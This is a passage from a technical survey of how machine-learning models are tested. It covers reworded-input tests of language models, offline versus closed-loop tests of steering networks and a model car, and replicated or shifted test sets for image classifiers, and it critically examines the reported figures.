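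Sometimes the relation being tested is doubtful. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) ran tests modelled on CheckList on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 50 examples for each of two tasks. Some failures look real, as when Gemini answered "yes" when asked whether the US military academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis, but "no" when the disease was spelled "scleorsis". But Racharak and colleagues also counted a failure when GPT-4o answered that Orange County requires aircraft to be quiet and then denied that it requires them to be silent. The change of answer was reasonable, because an airport can require aircraft to be quiet, but no airliner is silent.

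Their relation for negation has a similar problem. The formula assumes that the answer will reverse, but one of their examples changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means almost the same thing. Without background information, the two models passed 60% to 68% of the negation tests on questions, and it is unclear how many of the failures were errors by the models. Because testers expect some failures anyway, a badly chosen rule about language can remain in a test suite much longer than QuickCheck's misstated rule for reversing lists, which failed after one test and was easy to correct.

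### Checking the rewordings

Testers can reduce false alarms by discarding bad rewordings before counting failures. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) combined such a filter with a more deliberate choice of which words to change. Their method first hides each word in turn and measures how much the prediction changes, to find the word that most affects the model's decision. A second language model then weakens or removes that word, for instance changing "The acting was superb" to "The acting was good", which should still count as praise. In another version, it inserts a misleading word instead.

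The filter estimates the probability that the original implies the new version and the probability that the new version implies the original. It rejects the pair if either probability is 0.08 or lower. Checking both directions matters because a sentence usually implies a shorter version of itself, even if the shorter version has lost something important. The filter also rejects new versions that are much less fluent than the original.

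Chen and Besenk tested small models, with at most half a billion parameters, that classify film reviews, news stories and software issue reports. Deleting the most influential word from film reviews changed one model's prediction in 17.57% of cases. Filtering out rewordings classed as invalid removed about nine in ten of these apparent failures, leaving a failure rate of 1.71%.

Some of those rewordings were probably fine. In a human check of the first part of the filter, people judged that 66 of the 108 rejected texts had kept the right label, as had 179 (94.7%) of the 189 accepted texts. Even a small share of wrongly accepted texts matters because failures are rare. For the best combination, in which the most influential word guided a language model's rewrite, the average failure rate after filtering was 4.63%. If about 5% of accepted texts have a different right answer, and a model correctly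 changes its answer, these texts could account for many of the remaining failures. In one of Chen and Besenk's own examples, the method changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". Most readers would say that the sentiment had changed, but the scores given for this pair pass both parts of the filter.

When a language model weakened or removed a word, choosing the most influential word instead of a random one raised the failure rate only modestly, from 3.91% to 4.63%. For inserted words, the choice made no clear difference. Using a language model to do the rewriting helped more. People judged 74% of its weakened sentences to be both natural and correctly labelled, compared with 19% of sentences made by simply deleting a word. But generating and checking each rewrite took almost five seconds instead of a fifth of a second.

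### Newer models

The LLMorph study tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates should not be taken as estimates for the models of 2026. Research has grown quickly since then. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies, which also cover invented facts, conversations and agents. But even rewording tests published in 2026 have mostly used earlier models.

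Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, are among the newest models tested. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and scored the models' answers against the original labels. For each group of changes, they recorded the drop in accuracy under the most damaging one. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5. Typos, odd spacing and similar damage to words lowered it by 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in normal use. A language model judged that 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information, in a check partly backed by three human experts.

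Romanou and colleagues point out two possible explanations for the small effect of paraphrasing. The models may have become better at handling different wordings, or the paraphrases may have been too easy. GPT-4o wrote them, and it may have reworded the questions into the standard phrasing that language models handle best.

Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. A model that answers half of the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none scores 50%. A model that answers every question correctly in half of the wordings also scores 50%, but its success on any question depends entirely on the phrasing. Romanou and colleagues therefore separate the variation in correctness between questions from the variation between wordings of the same question. For some models, wording accounted for up to half of the total variation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026)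 reports a similar pattern for GPT-4.1. On one set of questions, paraphrasing lowered its accuracy only from 38.3% to 37.4%, but about 14% of the answers did not match between wordings.

The drops were larger in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), where paraphrasing lowered the average accuracy of six models from 61.5% to 56.4%, and referring to things indirectly lowered it to 54.5%. This fits the suspicion that models do better on questions worded like their training data. If so, rewording the questions gives a fairer test. But GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed under indirect wording, while Qwen3-235B, the most accurate of the six on the original questions, lost 14.6 points.

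*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on an average of 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, 38.2% in every wording, and 99.2% in at least one. Solving every wording is a severe standard, because a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions would solve all 20 only 36% of the time. The 38.2% therefore does not mean that Phi-4 fails most reworded problems. The paper also reports that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, but this is partly because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points.

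Thakur and colleagues' results depend on another language model, which checked that each rewording left the correct answer unchanged. When they used different models to write, check and score the rewordings, the average share of problems whose answers went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%, although the ranking of the tested models barely changed. They did not compare the checks with human judgement. In their opening example, a problem about the thickness of four books is reworded as a series of questions, and Phi-4's response is that there is too little information. The paper prints only part of that rewording, which gives none of the thicknesses, so Phi-4's response was correct if the rest omitted them too.

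## Driving networks tested on altered images, in simulation and on a track

A network that steers a car from camera images should choose about the same angle when an image is darkened, because the road has not moved. A tester can generate thousands of such pairs of original and darkened images from one recorded drive. But unlike classifying a text, steering affects the next input, since each turn of the wheel changes where the car goes and what the camera sees. Researchers have tested driving networks on altered recordings, in simulators and on a small physical car, and a network that passes one of these tests can fail the next.

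Most of the steering networks in these experiments come from a public competition that the online school Udacity ran in 2016. They take images from a front-facing camera and output a steering angle, but do not control speed or braking. They are much simpler than the driving system of a commercial robotaxi, so their failure rates are not estimates of how often a robotaxi would fail.

### DeepTest

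In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three of these networks, named Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. They altered images in nine ways, changing the brightness and contrast, adding blur, fog and rain, and shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the image. They brightened images by adding a constant to every pixel, raised contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant, and created fog and rain with filters in Adobe Photoshop.

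Requiring exactly the same angle for both images would cause many false alarms, because a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles. DeepTest instead requires

(h − a)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where h is the human driver's angle for the original image, a is the network's angle for the altered one, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance. The rule therefore relies on the original image's label, which the altered image inherits. Unlike a relation between two outputs, it can catch a network that gives the same wrong answer twice.

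It is unclear how strict this rule was, because two papers report Chauffeur's error differently. The networks express angles on a scale where 1 means 25°, and Tian and colleagues list a mean squared error of 0.06 for Chauffeur. At λ = 5, this allows a squared error of 0.3, or an angle almost 14° away from the driver's. But *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) lists nearly the same competition score, 0.058, as a root-mean-square error, the square root of the mean squared error. If that is right, and DeepTest squared the score before using it, the rule allowed an error of only about 3.4°.

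The number of violations, here for all three networks together, depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Simple changes | Rain | Fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

At λ = 5, Tian and colleagues report 6,339 violations, including 820 from combined changes. Almost two thirds of the total came from Rambo in fog. Chauffeur did worse in rain, with 650 violations against 201 in fog. This breakdown is more useful to a developer than the total because it shows which network is weak in which conditions.

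The DeepTest team inspected the images behind the 6,339 violations and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. The share was roughly 40% in the LLMorph tests of language models. The difference may be partly because DeepTest had already filtered the simple changes. Rotating an image by 30°, for example, may change the right steering angle, so DeepTest counted a simple change only at settings where the network's mean squared error stayed close to its error on the original images. But this filter depends on the accuracy of the network being tested. If a change that didn't affect the right steering angle made the network fail on most images, the average error would rise and the filter would exclude that change, hiding a serious weakness. Other test generators also produce invalid inputs, the subject of *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022).

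An altered image can also look unlike anything a camera would record, even when its correct answer hasn't changed. Tian and colleagues retrained the Epoch network on two thirds of their fog and rain images and tested it on the rest. Retraining reduced its error from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But the training and test images came from the same drive and used the same Photoshop effects, so the improvement may not carry over to real fog.

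### Points added to Apollo's lidar data

Apollo, a driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, detects obstacles partly with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Each frame of lidar data normally contains more than 100,000 points. A filter uses a map to discard points outside the region of interest, the roads and junctions where a car could drive. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles, and a third step draws a box around each one.

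In early 2018, two researchers tested these three steps with a metamorphic relation. After the tester adds a few random points to a frame outside the region of interest, the software should still find every obstacle it found before, because a speck of dust beyond the roadside should not hide a pedestrian.

For each number of added points, the researchers ran the software on 1,000 frames from Baidu's recordings, once with the extra points and once without, for a total of 6,000 runs.

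| Added points | Pairs of runs | Pairs in which the software found fewer obstacles after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

Adding ten points to one frame made the network miss a pedestrian, and adding 1,000 points to another made it miss three cars. Baidu's team confirmed that this could happen and suggested training the network on more varied data.

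The researchers compared the number of obstacles, not the obstacles themselves. If a real car vanished and a false one appeared, the count stayed the same and the test passed, so the table may understate the violations. But some of the lost obstacles may have been false detections in the original frame. The test also left out Apollo's radar and its tracker, which follows obstacles from one frame to the next. With either, the car might still register a pedestrian that the lidar software had missed in one frame. Real dust and rain do not scatter evenly at random, and they also fall on the road. *LiRTest*, a later tool for testing lidar software, includes changes that imitate weather.

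### Neuron coverage

DeepTest also combined several changes in one image, and chose the combinations using neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. *DeepXplore* (2017) had introduced neuron coverage as a better guide than code coverage to how thoroughly a set of inputs tests a network. DeepTest's search applied two random changes to an image, kept the result if it activated neurons that earlier inputs had not, and then altered it again.

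DeepTest provides little evidence that higher coverage finds more faults, although the idea is plausible, since a neuron that no test activates may contribute to behaviour that no test has checked. It reports a correlation of 0.78 between coverage and steering angle for Epoch, and of about −0.1 for the other two networks, but these correlations do not measure whether the steering was correct. The search produced the 820 violations from combined changes, but each of those images had been changed at least twice, and DeepTest did not apply its filter to them. The networks may have failed on them because they were more distorted. To find out, the team would have needed to compare them with equally distorted images chosen without regard to coverage.

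Coverage can also be close to its maximum before the search begins. In the largest of Rambo's three component networks, 100 unaltered images activated 97% of the neurons, yet Rambo accounted for over three quarters of all the violations. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports more corner cases found after coverage had reached 100%. In *DeepXplore*, by contrast, 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the network and threshold are specified. It also doesn't measure which neurons are active together, so two inputs can each activate half of the neurons without producing the combination that causes a failure.

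Harel-Canada and colleagues challenged the measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). The debate has since shifted to newer criteria, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one that treats each layer separately.

### How steering errors add up

DeepTest used images recorded while a human drove, so the next image showed the road from the human's position whatever steering angle the network chose. In closed-loop testing, the network's steering determines the next image, so an error on one image can affect everything that follows.

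Suppose a car travels at 30 km/h along a straight road, and its camera takes 20 images a second. The car moves about 42 cm between images. If it points 1° to the left, it drifts 42 × sin 1° ≈ 0.7 cm sideways in that time. For simplicity, treat a steering error as an error in the direction of travel. Four invented networks would then behave as follows:

| Steering error | Average error on a recording | Distance from the lane's centre after 10 seconds |
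| --- | --- | --- |
| 1° to the left every time | 1° | 1.45 m |
| 1° to the left and right in turn | 1° | under 1 cm |
| 1° to the left, less 2° for every metre the car is left of centre | 1° | 0.47 m |
| 3° to the left and right in turn | 3° | under 3 cm |

A test that allows an average steering error of up to 2.5° would fail the network that swings by 3° and pass the one that always steers 1° to the left, even though only the second would take the car more than a metre from the centre.

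The network that corrects itself drifts left until its correction equals its error, half a metre from the centre of the lane. If it corrected by only half a degree per metre, it would settle two metres from the centre and probably leave its lane. Testing on a recording of careful driving cannot distinguish these cases, because the recording contains few off-centre images. A network might even respond to off-centre images by steering further away, in which case its drift would accelerate.

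### Steering tests with and without the loop

Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often the two kinds of test disagree. They used three networks from the Udacity competition (Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda) and PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They described each driving scenario by 32 attributes, such as road type, weather and speed, and generated 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of attribute values.

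In the offline test, the simulator steered the car correctly while the network only predicted steering angles. The network passed if its average error was below 2.5°. In the closed-loop test, which the team calls online testing, the network steered, and it passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two limits correspond because a car travelling 2.5° off course at 30 km/h drifts about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds.

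| Network | Unsafe in the closed loop | Unsafe scenarios that the offline test passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | 76 of 90 | 40 (53%) |
| Chauffeur | 72 of 90 | 57 (79%) |
| Komanda | 76 of 90 | 53 (70%) |

In one of the missed failures, the network's error was below 1° in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre because the small errors accumulated. An offline failure was followed by a safe drive only twice, and both times the road was too short for the car to drift far. The team's earlier study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), found the same pattern in 50 scenarios. Its offline tests missed 22 of Autumn's 46 unsafe drives and 17 of Chauffeur's 41.

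For Autumn, 36 of the 37 scenarios that failed offline were unsafe in the closed loop. This figure makes offline failures look better at predicting danger than they are, because 84% of all Autumn's scenarios were unsafe and a random choice of scenarios would also have predicted danger well. The share of missed failures also depends on the limit of 2.5°. A stricter limit would miss fewer, though Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving it still leaves many disagreements.

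Closed-loop tests are slow, and some scenarios take 20 to 30 minutes to simulate. The team therefore looked for conditions in which the faster offline test would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, the best rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time. A rule predicting that Autumn's two results would differ on curved roads was right in about 95% of cases.

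The simulator may have caused some of the failures, because the networks were trained on real images. To check this, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of the real recording that had similar steering angles. On average, a network's errors on the simulated and real images differed by 0.7° for Autumn, 0.6° for Komanda and 2.0° for Chauffeur. The team considered differences below 2.5° small enough to treat simulated images as a reliable substitute. But Chauffeur's average error on the full set of real test images was about 1.4°, so a difference of 2.0° is large. The comparison between offline and closed-loop tests is still fair, because both used simulated images, but the number of unsafe drives might be quite different on a real road.

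### A model car and its simulated twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a physical car with a simulated copy. They used the Donkey Car, an open-source 1:16-scale electric car, which drove at up to 5 km/h around an 11-metre track. They built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and gave the simulated camera the same settings as the physical one.

Three kinds of driving network (Chauffeur, Epoch and NVIDIA's DAVE-2) were each trained twice, once on 30 laps driven by a person in the simulator and once on 30 laps of the real track. All six networks then completed 50 laps without leaving the track. Their steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulated and the physical car, but the cars' positions on the track did, and the physical car drove less smoothly. A tester who compared only the steering angles would have overestimated the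 simulator's fidelity.

The team then damaged the camera images during the drive. It used 19 effects, including blur, noise and artificial snow, at five strengths each. The physical car therefore "met" snow only in its images, never on the track. With three networks, this made 285 laps for each car:

| Outcome | Simulated car | Physical car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track but returned | 45 | 15 |
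| Left the track and did not return | 152 | 191 |

The physical car failed only slightly more often than the simulated one, in 72% of laps against 69%, but its failures were more serious. It left the track for good in 67% of laps, compared with 53% in the simulator. Epoch, however, completed more laps safely on the real track than in the simulator.

Developers most need to know how far they can trust a pass in the simulator. Stocco and colleagues examined 86 laps that the simulated car had completed safely. The physical car failed 25 of these (29%), and in 21 of those failures it left the track and did not return.

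The team measured each network's uncertainty in the simulator to decide which of these laps to repeat on the real track. It ran the network several times on the same image, each time with a random selection of neurons switched off, and recorded how much the steering angle varied. Repeating only the laps with above-median uncertainty would have avoided 44 of the 86 physical tests and caught 21 of the 25 failures. Repeating a random half would have caught only about 12 or 13. Stocco and colleagues report 5% missed failures, but they divide the four missed failures by all 86 laps; the share of the 25 real failures missed is 16%. They also estimate that the method saves about 13 hours at five minutes per test, although 44 such tests would take less than four hours.

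Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result. The team computed a faint pattern that pulls the steering to one side and added it to the camera images. The simulated car failed 32 of 36 laps and the physical car 22, and no attack was more damaging on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the noise in real images weakens the pattern, and conclude that developers can test such attacks in a simulator alone. This seems premature after 36 pairs of laps on one track, especially because software added the pattern directly to the images, and an attacker who puts a poster beside the road faces different conditions.

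The experiment also used different trained networks in the two settings, so differences in training may explain part of the difference in results. It does not show what happens when a developer moves one trained network from a simulator to a car. Full-size cars in traffic also face many problems that do not arise on an empty track. Robotaxis, for example, have passed stopped school buses on public roads.

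*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated a test of a pedestrian-detection system in a second industrial simulator, and Stocco and colleagues report that results from the two simulators agreed poorly. They recommend testing in several simulators, so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another.

### Generated driving scenes

Artificial-looking images are one possible cause of the gap between simulation and reality, and generative models can make them more realistic. Stocco and colleagues used one such model, CycleGAN, to help measure the physical car's position, because the car had no sensor for it. They trained CycleGAN to make simulated images look like photographs of the real track. Since the simulator provided the car's exact position in each image, they could use the converted images to train a second network to estimate position from real ones. The second network's average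 error was 2.3 cm on a track 52 cm wide. They also mention SurfelGAN, a method from the robotaxi company Waymo that generates realistic sensor data without hand-built virtual scenes.

A generative driving simulator produces new camera images as the car moves. If it responds correctly to the network's steering, it can combine the realism of a recording with the feedback of a closed loop. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing in industry, cites *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), which presents a closed-loop platform for evaluating networks that drive directly from sensor data.

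More realistic images would not correct the other causes of the gap that Stocco and colleagues point to, which are the delay before the wheels respond, surface friction and battery voltage. A generative model can also introduce its own errors. If it redraws a worn lane marking as a clear white line, the image looks realistic but the test becomes easier. Comparing individual images or steering angles could miss such problems, as it would have with the model car. Stronger evidence would come from driving the same network through the same scenarios in the generated world and on a real track, and counting how many it passes in simulation but fails on the track.

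## Image classifiers measured on newly collected test sets

Unlike a steering command, an image classifier's answer does not affect the next image it receives, so researchers can keep a model fixed, change only the images and measure how far its accuracy falls. The best-known experiment of this kind used new images that were meant to be as similar to the old ones as possible, and every model still lost accuracy.

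### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs, with 10,000 reserved for testing. ImageNet, in its usual version, has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, on which most papers report their accuracy. By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on both for almost ten years. This raised the worry of adaptive overfitting, in which developers repeatedly tune models against the same test images and gradually fit the models to them.

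Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by following the original procedures. The CIFAR-10 images came from Tiny Images, which holds 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords. The team looked up the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image and selected new pictures from the 25 most common keywords in each class. The keywords matter because a class can contain an odd mix of images. For example, the most common keyword for aeroplanes is "stealth bomber". One author chose about 9,000 candidates under the original labelling instructions, and another removed any that were unclear. The team then drew about 2,000 images in the original keyword proportions, leaving out near-copies of existing ones.

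The ImageNet procedure had four steps:

1. The team searched the photo site Flickr, the source of nearly all the original validation images, for pictures from the year after ImageNet's collection period, or two years where a class needed more. This produced 208,145 candidates.
2. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed the class in question. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids included some original validation images, so the same workers judged old and new.
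3. For each class, the team sorted the old images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions.
4. The authors reviewed every image by hand and replaced wrong ones and near-copies, which took 33 rounds.

They ran no classifiers on the new images until the sets were finished. They then tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet, including these:

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
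| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Best of the 34 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of the 34 | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | Best of the 67 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The ranking of the models hardly changed. No CIFAR-10 model moved by more than four places and no ImageNet model by more than five. A straight line also predicts the new accuracy well from the old:

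CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7
ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so later models gained more accuracy on the new images than on the old. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drops, these models should have gained less on the new images, because they had been tuned the most. Recht and colleagues concede that this doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

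They also ruled out several simpler explanations for the CIFAR-10 results. Sampling error was about one point. About 800 of the original test images were near-copies of training images, but removing them would lower a typical model's score by less than a point. Retuning one network's settings raised its accuracy on the new test set only from 85.3% to 85.8%. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

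People did not find the new CIFAR-10 images harder than the original ones. Nine graduate students classified the roughly 5% of images in each set that were hardest for the models, and their accuracy was on average 0.8 percentage points higher on the new images. But this check included only 115 new images.

For ImageNet, the results depended heavily on how the team chose among correctly labelled images. The team built two more test sets from the same candidates, one from images that at least 70% of the workers had selected and another from the most frequently selected images in each class.

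| How the new images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by this measure even the matched set should have been slightly easier than the original. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models fail on slightly harder images, but could not identify what made them harder.

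### A bias in the ImageNet replication

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the difficulty to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is, and the errors in that estimate do not cancel out when the old and new images come from different pools.

Suppose that workers select easy images 90% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time. Easy images make up 80% of the original dataset, which was already filtered, but only 20% of the raw search results. By Bayes' rule, among images that exactly eight of ten workers selected, about 95% are easy in the original dataset but only 52% are easy in the search results, because the search results contain many more hard images that could receive eight votes by chance. A tester who matches images by their votes would therefore replace mostly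 easy images with a mixture that is nearly half hard, even though the average vote would look the same in both sets.

Engstrom and colleagues couldn't detect this problem from the votes used to choose the images, so they collected new votes from 40 workers per image. In the new votes, the original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the replacements 80.7%, whereas the replacements had been two points higher in the first study. The team also repeated the matching using only the first study's data, with five votes per image instead of ten. The accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected under this explanation.

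They then estimated what the accuracy would have been if the original and new images had been equally recognisable. Reweighting the new images by their 40 votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. The jackknife, a standard statistical correction for the error that remains with 40 votes, reduced the drop to 4.6. Modelling the whole distribution of selection frequencies gave their final figure of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. That margin does not include error from choosing the wrong form of model, but all three methods remove at least half of the drop.

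Several things could explain the remaining gap. The correction ignores that some workers select more images than others, whatever the images show. The original images had also passed two rounds of judgement, first by the workers who built ImageNet and then by those of the replication, while the new images had passed only the second. The rest may be a real difference between the sets, or adaptive overfitting. After the correction, the slope of the ImageNet line is 1.01 ± 0.09, so the evidence against overfitting is weaker than it first seemed, although newer models still gain at least as much on the new images.

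Both papers conclude that the new ImageNet images were harder, but they interpret the 11.7-point drop in accuracy differently. Engstrom and colleagues argue convincingly that most of the drop comes from how the images were collected. Their correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, where the researchers who built the new test set chose the images themselves, without worker votes.

### WILDS

The replications changed as little as possible, but installing a classifier in a hospital or wildlife reserve usually changes much more, including the imaging equipment. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. Each example belongs to a domain, such as a hospital, a camera or a region, and the collection specifies which domains are for training and which are for testing.

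One dataset contains 455,954 small patches of tissue from slides taken at five hospitals, and the task is to decide whether each patch contains tumour. The test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data, and they look different mainly because hospitals stain and scan slides differently. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, fitted a range of models to the training patches. Among models that correctly classified 95% of held-out patches from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

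Another dataset contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. The model must identify the species of any animal in the picture, and the test photographs come from cameras not used in training. Each camera trap stays in one place, so its pictures share an angle, a background and much of their lighting. A model can learn to associate a particular clearing with deer, which improves its accuracy on other pictures from that camera but not on pictures from new ones. If developers split the photographs at random, the same cameras appear in both the training and test data, and the test score overstates how well the model will do on new cameras.

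In some of the datasets, the test domains also appear in training, and models are judged by their performance on the worst one. For instance, one model correctly classified land use in 55.3% of test satellite images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

Models trained with standard methods lost accuracy outside the training distribution on all ten datasets. Some training methods use domain labels to try to prevent this, for example by learning features that look the same in every hospital or by doing equally well on every group. Koh and colleagues found that the gap remained with existing methods. They also cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

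These results do not show how often a change of setting lowers accuracy, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which accuracy fell substantially. They considered but left out datasets on which it did not, including some for object recognition for driving in different locations and sentiment analysis of reviews by different users.

### Accuracy on the line

The straight lines in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet replications suggested that accuracy on new data might be predictable even when it is much lower. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and many kinds of shift. On most of the shifts, the models lay close to a line of the form

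Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b,

where a and b depend on the two datasets. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹ turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 97.7% into 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point of accuracy is harder to gain.

For example, with a = 1 and b = −0.45, a model at 90% falls to about 80%, and a model at 98% falls to about 95%. The better model loses three points instead of ten, but both lose the same amount on the stretched scale. The CIFAR-10 replication is similar, in that a line through its best and worst models has a slope of about 1.04 on the stretched scale. The slope of 1.69 is therefore largely an effect of measuring in percentage points. The best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the worst model's nearly doubled.

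A simple model shows how such a line could arise. Recht and colleagues give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty, and let the probability of a right answer be Φ(s − difficulty). If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

On the stretched scale, accuracy on any test set is then a linear function of skill, so accuracy on one test set is a linear function of accuracy on another. If the new images are harder on average but vary equally in difficulty, the slope is 1 and b is negative. The team offers this model as an illustration and does not claim that it is the true cause.

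The fit is extremely close for some shifts and poor for others. R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy (here on the stretched scale) that the line explains:

| Shift | R² |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 to its 2019 replication | 0.995 |
| ImageNet to its 2019 replication | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| New camera traps, pretrained models | 0.881 |
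| New camera traps, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with random noise | 0.44 |

Miller and colleagues list the camera traps among the shifts with precise linear trends, although an R² of 0.536 is low for that description. They found no precise trend for the tumour slides.

"Accuracy on the Line" partly explains why the linear trend is weaker for images with added noise. In its theoretical model, classifiers' accuracies on the original and shifted test sets fall on a line when the shift scales the natural variation in the images by the same factor in every direction. Ordinary random noise affects each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs vary together. Giving the noise the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93. But a developer cannot easily check whether images from a new hospital meet this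 condition.

The relation between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on new data can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can make the models with the highest original accuracy the least accurate on new data.

Where a line holds, the best model on the old test set will also be about the best on the new data, so the old test set is useful for choosing between models. Predicting the chosen model's accuracy on the new data also requires a and b. Finding them normally requires measuring several models on labelled data from the new setting, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) studies how to predict accuracy from the agreement between models instead.

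### Underspecification

The tumour classifiers are an example of underspecification, which means that the training data and the test score do not determine which of many different models the developer gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use this term in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

Suppose that in the training hospitals, patches with tumour have crowded cells and also happen to stain darker. One model learns to detect crowding and another learns to detect darkness, and both are right on 95% of held-out patches. A new hospital uses a stain that makes every patch dark. The first model still scores 95%, but the second classifies every patch as tumour and scores 50% if half the patches contain tumour. Testing on more patches from the original hospitals would not help to choose between the models unless some of those patches had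 crowded cells or dark staining but not both. A metamorphic test that darkened each patch and required the same answer would reveal the second model's reliance on darkness without data from the new hospital, but only if the tester already suspected that staining mattered.

Miller and colleagues tested tumour classifiers that differed in design and in random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. Accuracy at the new hospital still varied widely after the team averaged each design over ten training runs, so chance differences between seeds could not fully explain the variation. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable. Training on heavily altered copies of the patches reduced the variation considerably but did not eliminate it.

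Part of the variation may come from the test itself, because patches from the same slide, like frames from one car journey, are not independent. The team imitated this with CIFAR-10 by building a test set from altered copies of a few images, and accuracy varied more between models. Testing on data from a single new hospital may therefore give a misleadingly good or bad result, even with a very large number of patches.

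### Pretraining on larger collections

Developers now often start from a model already trained on a large, varied collection of images. They can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or use it "zero-shot", with no further training. Miller and colleagues tried both approaches with the models available in 2021.

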